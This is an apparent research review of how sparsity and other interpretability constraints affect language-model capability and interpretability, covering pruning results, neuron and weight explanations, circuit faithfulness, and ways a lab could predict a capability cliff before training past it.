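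*The Journey Matters* (2025) tested more than 80 ways of removing weights from language models during the main training run. The final loss closely followed the usual formula for dense models when the average number of weights over the whole run was used as the model's size. Suppose a model has 1 billion weights for the first quarter of training, falls steadily to 200 million over the next half and stays there. Its average is 600 million, so its loss should be close to that of a dense model with 600 million weights.

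Halving the final number to 100 million would lower the average only to 550 million, so the formula predicts a small rise in loss and no cliff. But the formula can't hold at every sparsity, because a model that ended with no weights would still have an average of 500 million over training, and it couldn't predict anything. The formula describes the range where loss rises smoothly but doesn't show where that range ends.

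### What to expect when constraining an existing model

If a lab removes weights from a finished language model without retraining it, results from current one-shot methods suggest that the loss will climb steeply somewhere between 60% and 80% sparsity. Retraining should remove most of that cliff, and the remaining rise in loss should look more like the gentle curves of models trained to be sparse. Removing layers is riskier, because retraining may not replace the missing depth.

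Starting from a trained model isn't a disadvantage in itself. Draye and colleagues cut most of the attention connections in trained models with little rise in loss, and Tamkin and colleagues got better results from adding codebooks to a trained model than to one with random weights. Both teams continued training under the constraint.

But a pruned model that avoids a cliff can still be worse than a dense model of similar size. Lee and colleagues used ELSA to prune OPT-1.3B to 90% sparsity, which left roughly 130 million weights and a perplexity of 45.4 on web text. OPT-125M, a dense model from the same family with about as many weights, has a perplexity of 26.6. At that sparsity, a lab that wanted only a small, capable model would have done better to use the dense one.

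Longer retraining would probably narrow this gap. ELSA used about 67 million tokens, a tiny fraction of what the original models trained on. *Pruning Large Language Models with Semi-Structural Adaptive Sparse Training* (2024) retrained Llama 2 7B on 7 billion tokens, about 100 times as many, under a milder constraint that puts zeros in a regular pattern. The retrained model came close to the dense model's perplexity, and the sparse models consistently beat smaller dense models of similar parameter count.

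Interpretability may also require far more sparsity than these experiments tested. Gao and colleagues' sparsest models keep about 1 weight in 1,000, whereas the sparsest ELSA model keeps 1 in 100. Reducing the weights kept from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 raised ELSA's loss by 0.55. If the next tenfold cut added the same amount, Llama 2 7B would reach a loss of about 4.2, or a perplexity of about 70. This estimate assumes that the loss keeps rising smoothly, even though a few layers could lose nearly all their connections at that sparsity.

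## Does interpretability keep improving as the constraint tightens?

Constrained models are easier to interpret than ordinary ones on several measures, but the gains don't always continue as the constraint tightens. In weight-sparse transformers, circuits kept shrinking up to the sparsest models tested, while another measure of interpretability got worse. Too much activation sparsity made models both less capable and harder to interpret. Once tightening the constraint reduces capability without improving interpretability, a lab has a reason to stop, even if the cliff is still far away. That point is hard to locate because scores can improve without the model becoming easier to understand.

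### Describing neurons

The largest measured gain for individual neurons comes from the models that Korznikov and colleagues trained on children's stories. For each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, a language model reads the passages that activate the neuron most and writes a description. It then gets 20 new passages, ten that activate the neuron and ten that don't, and has to tell them apart using only the description. The score is the share it gets right, so guessing would give 0.5.

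| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, eight active neurons per layer | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Most of the gain comes from the limit on active neurons, and some comes from extra width. The sparse model scores 3.5 times as far above chance as the dense model with the same loss. But the comparison includes only one sparse model, so it can't show whether neurons keep getting easier to describe from K = 64 to K = 8 or stop improving somewhere in between.

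The score also gives most weight to strong activations, because Korznikov and colleagues chose the active passages in proportion to how strongly each one activates the neuron. A neuron that responds strongly to loud noises and weakly to a dozen unrelated things could still score well.

This worry goes back to an early attempt to build interpretable language models. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) replaced the usual activation function with one that makes active neurons in a layer reduce each other's output. It turns the activations into shares that add up to 1, as attention does, and multiplies each activation by its share. If four neurons have activations of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the first keeps about 3.8, but if all four have an activation of 1, each drops to 0.25.

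In blinded tests, people could readily understand a larger share of the neurons, and the model lost little or no capability. But Elhage and colleagues also found signs that the new function made some features clearer by "hiding" others, which became even harder to interpret. The function shrinks weak activations without removing them, so later layers could still use information that a person looking at the strong ones would miss. A limit of K active neurons sets all the others to exactly zero, so less information can be hidden this way, although some of the K may still be only weakly active.

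### Explaining single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim remove one weight at a time, record which predictions change, and have a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. For one weight in a model of Python code, the rule was that it matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

To check a rule, the researchers keep the weight only where the rule applies and remove it everywhere else. This has to recover at least 75% of the performance lost by removing the weight completely. Keeping the weight only where the rule doesn't apply has to recover at most 25%. The rule must also cover no more than half of the text, since otherwise a rule that always applies would pass for every weight.

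They scored each rule on the text used to write it, then on ten new samples. The last column counts a weight only if its rule reliably passes on the new samples.

| Model | Nonzero weights explained, same text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

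The two story models have the same architecture, so they give the fairest comparison. The sparse one has 1.6 times as many explained weights as the dense one on the original text, and more than six times as many on new text. Most of the rules for the dense models described only chance patterns in the original text, so testing on that text alone would badly underestimate the benefit of sparsity.

The order matters more than the percentages, which changed by up to about 30 points when a different language model wrote the rules, while the order stayed the same. The rules can describe only a few neighbouring words, so the method misses weights that respond to meaning or to something much earlier in the text. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

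Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that zero weights are trivially interpretable, so most of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation. But if 99% of the weights are zero, 99% of the parameters count as explained before anyone has explained any of the nonzero weights. That share would keep rising with sparsity even if the nonzero weights became harder to understand.

### Where tightening stops helping

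Gao and colleagues found that activation sparsity can go too far. They also found that tightening the limit on nonzero weights kept making circuits smaller but made features work less like on/off switches. To test this, they allowed each part of a circuit only two values, one for low activations and one for high, and measured how much worse the circuit did its task. If the circuit does about as well, a person needs to know only whether each feature is present. Among models with the same total number of weights, those with more nonzero weights generally did better on this test, though the results were very noisy.

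A lower score doesn't always mean that a circuit is harder to understand. In the circuit that counts nested brackets, one feature has three clear values, for outside a list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list. This feature scores worse on the test although its meaning is simple. Still, the two measures improve in opposite directions, so a lab's choice of measure could determine where it stops.

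Circuit size also leaves out connections that a task doesn't use. The bracket circuit has four connections, but its parts have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues think the circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task. The circuit for closing quotation marks is more encouraging, since it uses nine of the 41 connections its parts have.

In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a constraint that can be applied to more or fewer layers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers had already built one for each layer of a language model and labelled the features. Kravets and colleagues connected an image model to this language model and penalized image information that the autoencoders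 couldn't reconstruct.

To measure their matching rate, another language model judges whether at least one label among the three strongest features at each layer describes something in the image. On average, the constraint roughly tripled this rate in their main model. Constraining more layers raised the rate up to a point. With all 26 layers constrained, it was slightly below its peak, mostly because of a drop in the last layers, but still well above that of the unconstrained model. They chose to constrain only the first five layers because this kept performance closest to the original, although it did not give the highest matching rate.

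A match requires only one suitable label out of three, even if the feature responds to the wrong part of the image. With the image model CLIP, the strongest response fell on the labelled object only 20% of the time, compared with 93% for DINOv2. Kravets and colleagues therefore also changed features and checked the effect. With DINOv2, replacing "cat" with "dog" in the part of an image that showed a cat made the model describe a dog on the same couch. On a scale from 0 to 2, such replacements averaged 1.46 with the constraint and 0.06 without it. This is much better evidence that the model uses the features as labelled than the matching rate is.

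### Dead neurons

When only a few neurons can be active at once, some may almost never activate, so they get little or no training signal and stay dead. In Korznikov and colleagues' models with eight active neurons, 3.5% of neurons were dead at a width of 8,192 and 22.9% at 16,384, even though training regularly restarted neurons that had become inactive. The wider model had about 12,600 living neurons per layer, compared with about 7,900 in the narrower one. Doubling the width therefore added about 60% more living neurons, which is a diminishing return but not a collapse.

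Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) report far higher rates in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* and describe them as a collapse of interpretability. They attached a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 neurons to a small image VAE and gradually cut the number of active neurons from 500 to 50. In a second version, they used an L1 penalty instead. They call a neuron specialized if its activity carries enough information about one known property of the image, such as the colour of the floor. Their figures for pictures of coloured 3D shapes are as follows.

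| Constraint | Dead | Living neurons | Specialized neurons | Specialized share of living |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 active | 4.8% | 7,800 | 905 | 12% |
| 50 active | 62.7% | 3,060 | 328 | 11% |
| L1 penalty | 90.6% | 770 | 86 | 11% |

The last column makes the collapse look less serious. With 50 active, the network lost 64% of its specialized neurons and 61% of its living ones. With the L1 penalty, it lost about nine-tenths of each. In both cases, the remaining neurons were about as likely to be specialized as before. People can't misread a dead neuron, but the loss does harm because fewer neurons are left to represent the same images, and properties that lost their specialized neurons may now be spread over several others. Training for another 100 epochs revived few of the dead neurons.

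On simpler pictures, the evidence for a loss of specialization is weaker because two tables in the paper disagree. One lists 1,188 specialized neurons with 50 active, while the other lists 1,188 with 500 active and 328 with 50 active. The count also depends heavily on the cutoff, and for these pictures it falls from 2,536 to 4 as the required information rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

Roy and colleagues emphasize that a global measure, the mutual information gap, stayed stable while neurons died. The gap is high when each property of the image is represented mainly by one latent. But it is measured on the VAE's ten latents, not on the dying neurons, so there is little reason to expect it to change as neurons die. The gap also varied a lot between runs. On the simpler pictures with an L1 penalty, it averaged 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.25.

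Rates of dead neurons are hard to compare across studies because the definition of "dead" varies. Roy and colleagues count a neuron as dead if it is active on fewer than one input in 1,000, while Korznikov and colleagues use one in a million. The sparse transformer that scored 0.866, one of the most interpretable models, has eight of its 8,192 neurons active at a time. Its average neuron is therefore active on slightly less than one token in 1,000 and would be dead by Roy and colleagues' definition.

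### Sparse weights without simpler decisions

A constraint can also work as designed and still leave the model's decisions as complicated as before. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) compares pruned image transformers with the original at several levels, from weights to whole decisions. Pruning made the weights more modular, meaning they split more cleanly into groups with few connections between them. A measure of modularity rose from 0.27 in the original to 0.54 with 70% of the weights removed and 1.03 with 90% removed.

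Zhang found that removing most of a model's weights did not make its circuits simpler. For each of 100 classes, such as "American alligator", Zhang looked for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and other internal units) that reproduced the model's decisions about that class. These circuits contained 15.0% of the nodes in the original model and 15.8% in models retrained after 70% or 90% of their weights were removed. With 90% removed, accuracy also fell from 83.7% to 61.5%.

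If Zhang had counted weights instead of nodes, the circuits would have looked about three times smaller at 70% sparsity and nine times smaller at 90%. But pruning had removed weights throughout the model, and the circuits' share of the remaining weights was no smaller. Gao and colleagues' 16-fold reduction also counts connections, so some or all of it may come from the same effect. Fewer connections are easier to trace either way, but they don't show that the model uses fewer parts to reach a decision.

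Retraining can also distort these comparisons. In the original model, the neurons most important for a class distinguished it from other classes with a score of 0.853, where 0.5 is chance. Retraining that model without pruning lowered the score to 0.773. A model that was 70% pruned and retrained scored 0.791, so its drop from 0.853 isn't evidence of damage from pruning.

Another common test deletes the pixels that an explanation marks as important and measures how quickly the model loses confidence. Pruned models did better on this test, but only because they lost confidence no matter which pixels were deleted. The explanations' advantage over deleting pixels in random order fell from 0.18 to 0.01 at 90% sparsity.

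Zhang suggests that a network trained under a constraint can organize its computation around that constraint, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that is already organized. If so, pruning a model until it is as sparse as one of Gao and colleagues' models won't necessarily make it easier to understand.

### Do small circuits show what the model does?

In February 2026, a researcher who had replicated Gao and colleagues' main results argued that the search for small circuits can produce misleading ones, because a circuit can do the task alone without working the way the full model does. In the replication, which measured circuit size in nodes, weight-sparse models still had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks, with a weaker and less consistent advantage on the third. This supports Zhang's distinction between training and pruning.

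One test used a nonsense task that the model had no reason to have learned, in which a circuit had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The real version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about ten nodes. The search can therefore assemble a working circuit from parts that the model never used together for that purpose.

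In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The two people always had different genders in the examples used to search for circuits, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong because they used this shortcut, which the full model could not have been relying on.

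Part of the problem is that transformers rescale their activations between layers. When the search removes most of a model, the remaining activations are smaller and the rescaling amplifies them, so a few nodes can have the effect of many. Preventing this amplification made the circuits much larger. Zhang also limited it and found that without the limit, pruned models' circuits could look smaller than the original model's.

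The objection may apply less strongly to Gao and colleagues' own circuits, because they froze removed nodes at their average activation, whereas the replication set them to zero. The replication's author accepts that averages may give more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues had also acknowledged that their method isn't a complete test. A stricter test replaces each removed node with its value on randomly chosen text, and they found this much harder to pass in early attempts.

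There is some evidence that the circuits describe the full model. Removing only the circuit for a task severely damaged performance on that task. The bracket circuit measures nesting by averaging a signal over the text so far, so a long enough list should dilute the signal and make the model fail to detect the nesting. This prediction held for the full model and for dense models of similar capability.

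In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao argues that weight sparsity is a very direct way to ensure that the interactions between a model's parts are sparse. The objection is compatible with this claim because it concerns how researchers choose which parts to include. In a discussion of the replication, another researcher suggested removing random or deliberately awkward combinations of the other nodes instead of removing them all at once. A circuit that still works after these removals is less likely to depend on errors that happen to cancel out.

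The replication's author proposes repeating the comparison between sparse and dense models using a circuit search that rewards faithfulness. Repeating it at each level of sparsity would also show whether interpretability keeps improving up to the sparsest models. The existing curves plot the size of the smallest circuit the search can find, which could keep shrinking after the model's computation has stopped getting simpler.

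## How could a lab predict where the cliff lies?

Nobody seems to have predicted a capability cliff in a language model before training past it. A lab could calculate thresholds from its data, extrapolate from small models, watch for warning signs as a constraint tightens, or measure how much compression a finished model tolerates, but each approach has a serious gap. The best plan is probably to train small models past the cliff and use the results to predict where it lies for the next size up.

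| Approach | What goes in | What comes out | Tests so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds from data | The probability of each label for each example | Values of β where the best encoder changes | Image classification with up to ten classes | Covers only limits on information |
| Scaling law | Losses of small models | The expected loss of a larger one | Sparse language models with up to 7.68 billion weights, counting zeros | Assumes a smooth curve |
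| Warning signs | A model under a slowly tightening constraint | Signs that its solution is about to disappear | Small networks under a squared-weight penalty | May not appear under L0 penalties or budgets |
| Compression tolerance | A finished model | The amount of rounding or pruning it survives | Language models with up to 6.9 billion weights | Ignores most of what retraining can repair |

### Thresholds calculated from data

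Wu and Fischer's search for transitions in the information bottleneck starts from a table of probabilities, with a row for each example and a column for each class. The table for the CIFAR10 training images has 50,000 rows and ten columns. In language modelling, each row would represent the text before a given position, and each column a possible next token. A million positions, about as many as in a few novels, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give a table of 50 billion numbers, or 100 gigabytes at two bytes each.

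The calculation would be large, but a big lab could run it. On each pass, the algorithm compares every row with every code the encoder can use. With 50,000 codes, one pass would take about five seconds on an H100 chip running at full speed. If there were 10,000 transitions and each took 1,000 passes, the search would take one chip about 19 months, or 1,000 chips about 14 hours. These are rough guesses, and the number of passes rises steeply close to a transition.

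A lab could shrink the table by sorting the tokens into, say, 100 groups. This can only raise the calculated β at which the encoder begins to learn, because any pattern that predicts the groups also predicts the tokens. The lab would then expect total collapse to come earlier in the tightening than it actually does.

But a lab can learn little about a language model from the point of total collapse, because that point depends on the easiest thing to predict. Some things in text are very easy to predict, such as the second half of a rare name that the model reads as two tokens. If one rare token appears only where the context makes it 99% certain, the formula 1/ρ² gives a threshold of at most about 1.01, and the threshold can never be below 1. A model just above that point might be able to finish a few names and do nothing else. The thresholds for subtler distinctions lie at higher β, where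 the algorithm seemed to miss transitions on CIFAR10.

Wu and Fischer also derived a version of the threshold that is computed from the encoder's weights instead of a table of probabilities. It needs matrices with a row and a column for every weight, so for an encoder with a billion weights, each matrix would have 10¹⁸ entries. Their experiments don't test this version. Both versions apply only to a penalty on information, so a lab that limits nonzero weights or active neurons would need a different theory.

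### A good fit can miss a cliff

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the losses of some models and use to predict the losses of others, usually larger ones. Korznikov and colleagues' formula misses the measured loss of their main story model by 1.7%, even though they included that model in the fit. That error is larger than the change the formula predicts from halving K, the number of active neurons per layer.

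The formula also can't represent a cliff, because it is a power law. It predicts that each halving of K raises the loss by the same 1%, whether K falls from 64 to 32 or from 2 to 1. At the main model's width, it predicts a loss of 1.487 with a single active neuron per layer.

The formula's good fit inside the grid is no evidence about whether there is a cliff outside it. If the loss doubled as soon as K fell below 6, the formula would fit the 35 models just as well, because they all have K = 8 or more and their losses would be unchanged.

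A lab can at least test whether the formula extrapolates within the grid. Korznikov and colleagues released all 35 models, so anyone could fit the formula to those with K = 16 or more and see how well it predicts the seven with K = 8.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) offers a more flexible formula, which joins several power laws with smooth bends. It reports accurate extrapolation for pruned models and for mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their parts on each input. A formula like this can describe a cliff once a lab has measurements on both sides of it. But if the bend is sharp, the measurements before it are almost the same wherever it lies, so the lab can't use them to locate it.

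### Sparse scaling laws that faced a real test

Several groups have fitted a law to smaller sparse models and then checked it on larger ones. *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models* (Frantar, Riquelme et al., 2023) and *When Data Is Scarce* (Wu, Xiao et al., 2026) did this for language models, and *On the Predictability of Pruning Across Scales* (2020) did it for image networks.

| Work | Models in the fit | Larger models in the test | Result |
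|---|---|---|---|
| Frantar and colleagues | 48 models with up to 85 million nonzero weights, 0–87.5% sparse | One model with 575 million nonzero weights, 75% sparse | Prediction close to the measured loss |
| Wu, Xiao and colleagues | Up to 1.92 billion weights, counting zeros, and 0–93.75% sparse | Up to 7.68 billion weights, counting zeros | R² of 0.914, compared with 0.982 in the fit |
| *On the Predictability of Pruning Across Scales* | Narrow, shallow networks on CIFAR10 | Wider and deeper networks | Average error below 7% |

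These results are encouraging for predicting the effect of size. But the language-model tests did not go beyond the sparsity levels used to fit the laws, so they don't show whether the laws hold under a tighter constraint.

Frantar and colleagues' law has the form

loss = (a(1 − S)^b + c) · N^(−d) + a term for the amount of data + a constant

where S is the sparsity and N is the number of nonzero weights. With N fixed, a higher S means a larger network with more places to put the same number of weights, and the formula always gives it a lower loss. In practice, Frantar and colleagues sometimes saw slightly higher losses when only one weight in 64 remained. They suspected imperfect pruning and training, and left such cases outside the law. Gao and colleagues' sparsest models keep about one weight in 1,000, far beyond that point.

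Wu, Xiao and colleagues included an upturn in loss at high sparsity in their formula. With the number of nonzero weights fixed, their models' losses fell as sparsity rose, then levelled off or rose slightly. They attribute the upturn to a shortage of data for the larger network. They did not test the sparsest settings for the models with the most nonzero weights, so their experiment doesn't show what happens there.

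Some impressive error figures measure only how well a law fits existing data. The law in *The Journey Matters* has an average error of 0.016 in loss, but this was measured on the same 30 models used to set its coefficients, none more than 80% sparse. Small irregularities can also prevent reliable extrapolation, as dips in the pruned networks' error did for *On the Predictability of Pruning Across Scales* on ImageNet, a large image collection.

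### Flattening before a jump

If a developer slowly tightens the interpretability constraint on a model, the model's capability drops suddenly when its current solution stops being a minimum of the total loss. Before that happens, the loss surface around the solution flattens in at least one direction. A lab could try to track the surface's curvature, or how sharply it bends, as a warning.

The linear network with three layers of weights shows how this might work. The table tracks the network's feature of strength 0.95 as the squared-weight penalty rises. It gives the curvature in the direction in which the weights in all three layers shrink together.

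| λ | Curvature of total loss | Error, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.60 | 0% |
| 0.20 | 3.53 | 5% |
| 0.30 | 2.39 | 14% |
| 0.371 | 1.48 | 25% |
| 0.413 | 0.83 | 36% |
| 0.441 | 0 | 56%, then 100% |

Near this kind of jump, curvature falls with the square root of the remaining distance, so a lab can estimate where the collapse will occur by extending a straight line through the squared curvatures to zero. Using the curvatures at λ = 0.371 and λ = 0.413, this method predicts a collapse at 0.432, slightly before the true one at 0.441. A line through the unsquared curvatures would put it at 0.466, which is too late.

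In *Geometry of Learning*, Ersoy and Wiesner measured the curvature of the error surface in small nonlinear networks with 15 neurons per hidden layer. The networks learned to predict one or two numbers from correlated artificial data while the penalty rose in small steps. Two measures of overall curvature changed at the same points as capability. This happened once in networks with one output and twice in networks with two. But Ersoy and Wiesner identified these points after the sweep, so the experiment doesn't show how much warning a lab would get.

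The abstract of that paper swaps the two transition orders and claims more than the text supports. It describes a test of curvature on handwritten digits with a variational autoencoder, but the text reports separate experiments that trained an ordinary classifier on the digits with a squared-weight penalty and the autoencoder-like model on the artificial data. The paper plots no curvature for either.

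Ersoy and colleagues later measured curvature on the digits themselves. They changed the penalty to pull the weights towards a point close to the fourth of their five main transitions, instead of towards zero. As the network approached that point, the error surface began to curve downwards in one direction, as the theory predicts. However, they had to know where the transition was to choose the point.

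The proposed formula for the critical penalty strength can't locate a transition by itself. In any fully trained network, the slope of the error exactly balances the pull of the penalty, so the formula returns the penalty strength λ used in training.

A downward curve in the error does not always mean a jump is near. In the linear network with three layers of weights, the curve appears at λ = 0.413, shortly before the feature vanishes. With two layers, it appears at λ = 0.633, but the feature then fades gradually until λ = 0.95.

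### Cheaper signs

Slower convergence is another sign of flattening, and a lab can observe it without calculating curvature. Close to a minimum, the number of training steps needed to halve the remaining distance is inversely proportional to the curvature. In the three-layer example, halving the distance takes 3.8 times as many steps at λ = 0.371 as with no penalty, and 6.8 times as many at λ = 0.413. Labs rarely train language models until the loss stops falling, so a lab would have to hold the constraint and the learning rate steady while measuring how long the loss takes to settle.

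Differences between seeds may also help locate the cliff. When Ersoy and Wiesner trained a new network at every λ, some networks near the transition learned the task and others ended with all weights near zero. The collapse also came at a lower λ than when they tightened a trained network step by step. A lab whose model still works could train a few new ones under the same constraint. If some of them fail, the working model may be close to collapse, though new models can also fail because they are harder to train.

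This comparison also tests for hysteresis, which the linear theory predicts at a jump but not at a kink. A persistent gap between models that started under a tight constraint and models that started under a loose one would suggest a jump, if both had enough time to settle.

Under many interpretability constraints, curvature may not change before a cliff. A squared-weight penalty weakens a feature before removing it, which flattens the surface. An L0 penalty is the same for every nonzero weight, so it leaves the curvature around a feature unchanged until the feature disappears. A budget that removes whole neurons or connections could be just as abrupt. Ersoy and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple feed-forward networks, so it is unclear how these signs would behave in a transformer. Shi and colleagues' crossing point may be a more useful indicator for removing layers, though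 it is based on only three models.

### How much compression a finished model tolerates

A lab could also damage a finished model and measure how much damage it withstands. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects this tolerance to singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different settings of the weights give the same predictions.

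Their main quantity is the local learning coefficient (LLC). Consider all the settings of the weights near a trained model that raise its loss by less than ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^LLC. In a simple model with two weights that both affect the loss, the LLC is 1, so cutting ε to a hundredth also cuts the volume to a hundredth. If one of the weights has no effect, the LLC is ½ and the volume falls only to a tenth. A model with a lower LLC has more room for its weights to change, so it should tolerate more compression. For a model with d weights, the theory gives roughly

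bits per weight = (LLC / d) · log₂(1/ε)

Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded every weight to one of a limited set of levels and looked for the fewest levels that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. Over long stretches of training, the number of levels needed rose linearly with the estimated LLC, with an R² of at least 0.98. The fits leave out some stages of training. The LLC and the number of levels also both tend to rise as training continues, which may account for part of the match.

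They chose 0.5 because the loss curves have a knee at about that height, beyond which further rounding does much more damage. A lab using this threshold would be warned late, since a rise of 0.5 multiplies perplexity by 1.65, while the largest single step in Takahashi and colleagues' sweep over K raised the loss by only 0.079.

The method gave no threshold for pruning, which resembles a sparsity constraint more than rounding does. Urdshals and colleagues removed attention heads at random and retrained each model for 1,000 steps, but many of the resulting curves were too rugged to compare with the LLC. LLC estimates also depend on settings that lack a firm theoretical justification. Compute is less of an obstacle, since one estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on a single H200 chip.

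Compression tolerance is most useful for finding safe settings. If a finished model works almost as well with half its neurons off, then a good model exists under that limit. But failure doesn't prove that no good model exists, because a model that fails at 70% sparsity may recover with retraining, as pruned language models have.

The evidence on how tolerance for inactive neurons changes with model size is also mixed. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) finds that larger models generally tolerate a higher share of inactive neurons, and that the limit for a given model varies by task. Limits measured on small models would therefore tend to be conservative for larger ones. But Takahashi and colleagues found that keeping the same number of active units raised the loss more in deeper models. A lab would have to measure the trend for its own constraint.

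### A sweep that looks for the cliff

The following sweep is a proposal based on this evidence. Researchers have tried most of its steps separately, but apparently nobody has combined them to predict a cliff in a language model.

| Step | Tried so far |
|---|---|
| Set budgets and train at several sizes | Yes, in small sparse language models |
| Tighten until the models fail | In image networks and pruned language models, but not in the main sweeps of language models trained to be sparse |
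| Add runs where the slope changes | Not in those sweeps, which used fixed grids |
| Compare tightening, loosening and fresh training | In small networks under a squared-weight penalty |
| Score skills separately | For digits under a squared-weight penalty, and only partly in sparse language models |
| Predict the threshold at the next size | For losses and training settings, but not for cliffs |

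The lab would first choose its skills and scores, then train models at three small sizes. At each size, it would halve the budget repeatedly until the models did no better than a trivial baseline, such as predicting each token from the one before it. Failed runs take little compute at this scale, and they provide measurements from beyond the cliff.

If one halving of the budget does much more damage than the one before, the lab would train another model midway between the two budgets, then repeat this on whichever side has the larger fall in performance. Five rounds narrow a factor of two in the budget to about 2%. If nearly all of the fall remains inside that small interval, the lab can treat it as a jump. If the fall divides more evenly as the intervals shrink, it is a steep slope. The lab should measure individual skills as well as the average loss, since skills may fail at different budgets.

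Around each large fall in capability, the lab would tighten the constraint on a working model, loosen it on a failed one and train new models, with several seeds for each. This would give a range of budgets, from loose ones where nearly every run works to tight ones where nearly every run fails.

The lab would next extrapolate the position of the cliff to a larger model. Suppose that a skill disappears below 100,000 nonzero weights in a model with 20 million weights, below 140,000 in one with 40 million, and below 200,000 in one with 80 million. These invented thresholds grow by a factor of about 1.4 each time the model doubles in size, so the lab would predict 280,000 for a model with 160 million weights. It would write down a range around that figure, based on the spread between seeds, and then train models on both sides of the range. If the skill appears below the range or is missing above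 it, the lab should repeat the full sweep at 160 million before training larger models.

Two papers are good precedents for committing to a prediction before seeing the results. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) froze its predictions of the best learning rate and batch size for a mixture-of-experts model with 12 billion weights before looking at the test losses. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to particle-physics models, then predicted the losses of five new ones that used up to 113 times as much compute, with errors of at most 0.66%. Both papers predicted quantities that change smoothly with size, but the position of a cliff may be less regular.

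The sweep can use much less compute than the final training run. If training data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the size. For a final model with 1.28 billion weights, 40 runs at each of the three small sizes would then use about 20% of the final run's compute, and six runs at 160 million weights would add about 9%.

A sweep like this can't predict what will happen to skills the small models never learn. If no model with 80 million weights can do multi-step arithmetic, even without a constraint, there is no threshold to extrapolate. For those skills, the lab would have to tighten the constraint gradually on a larger model that already has them, test after each step, and keep the last checkpoint that still has them.
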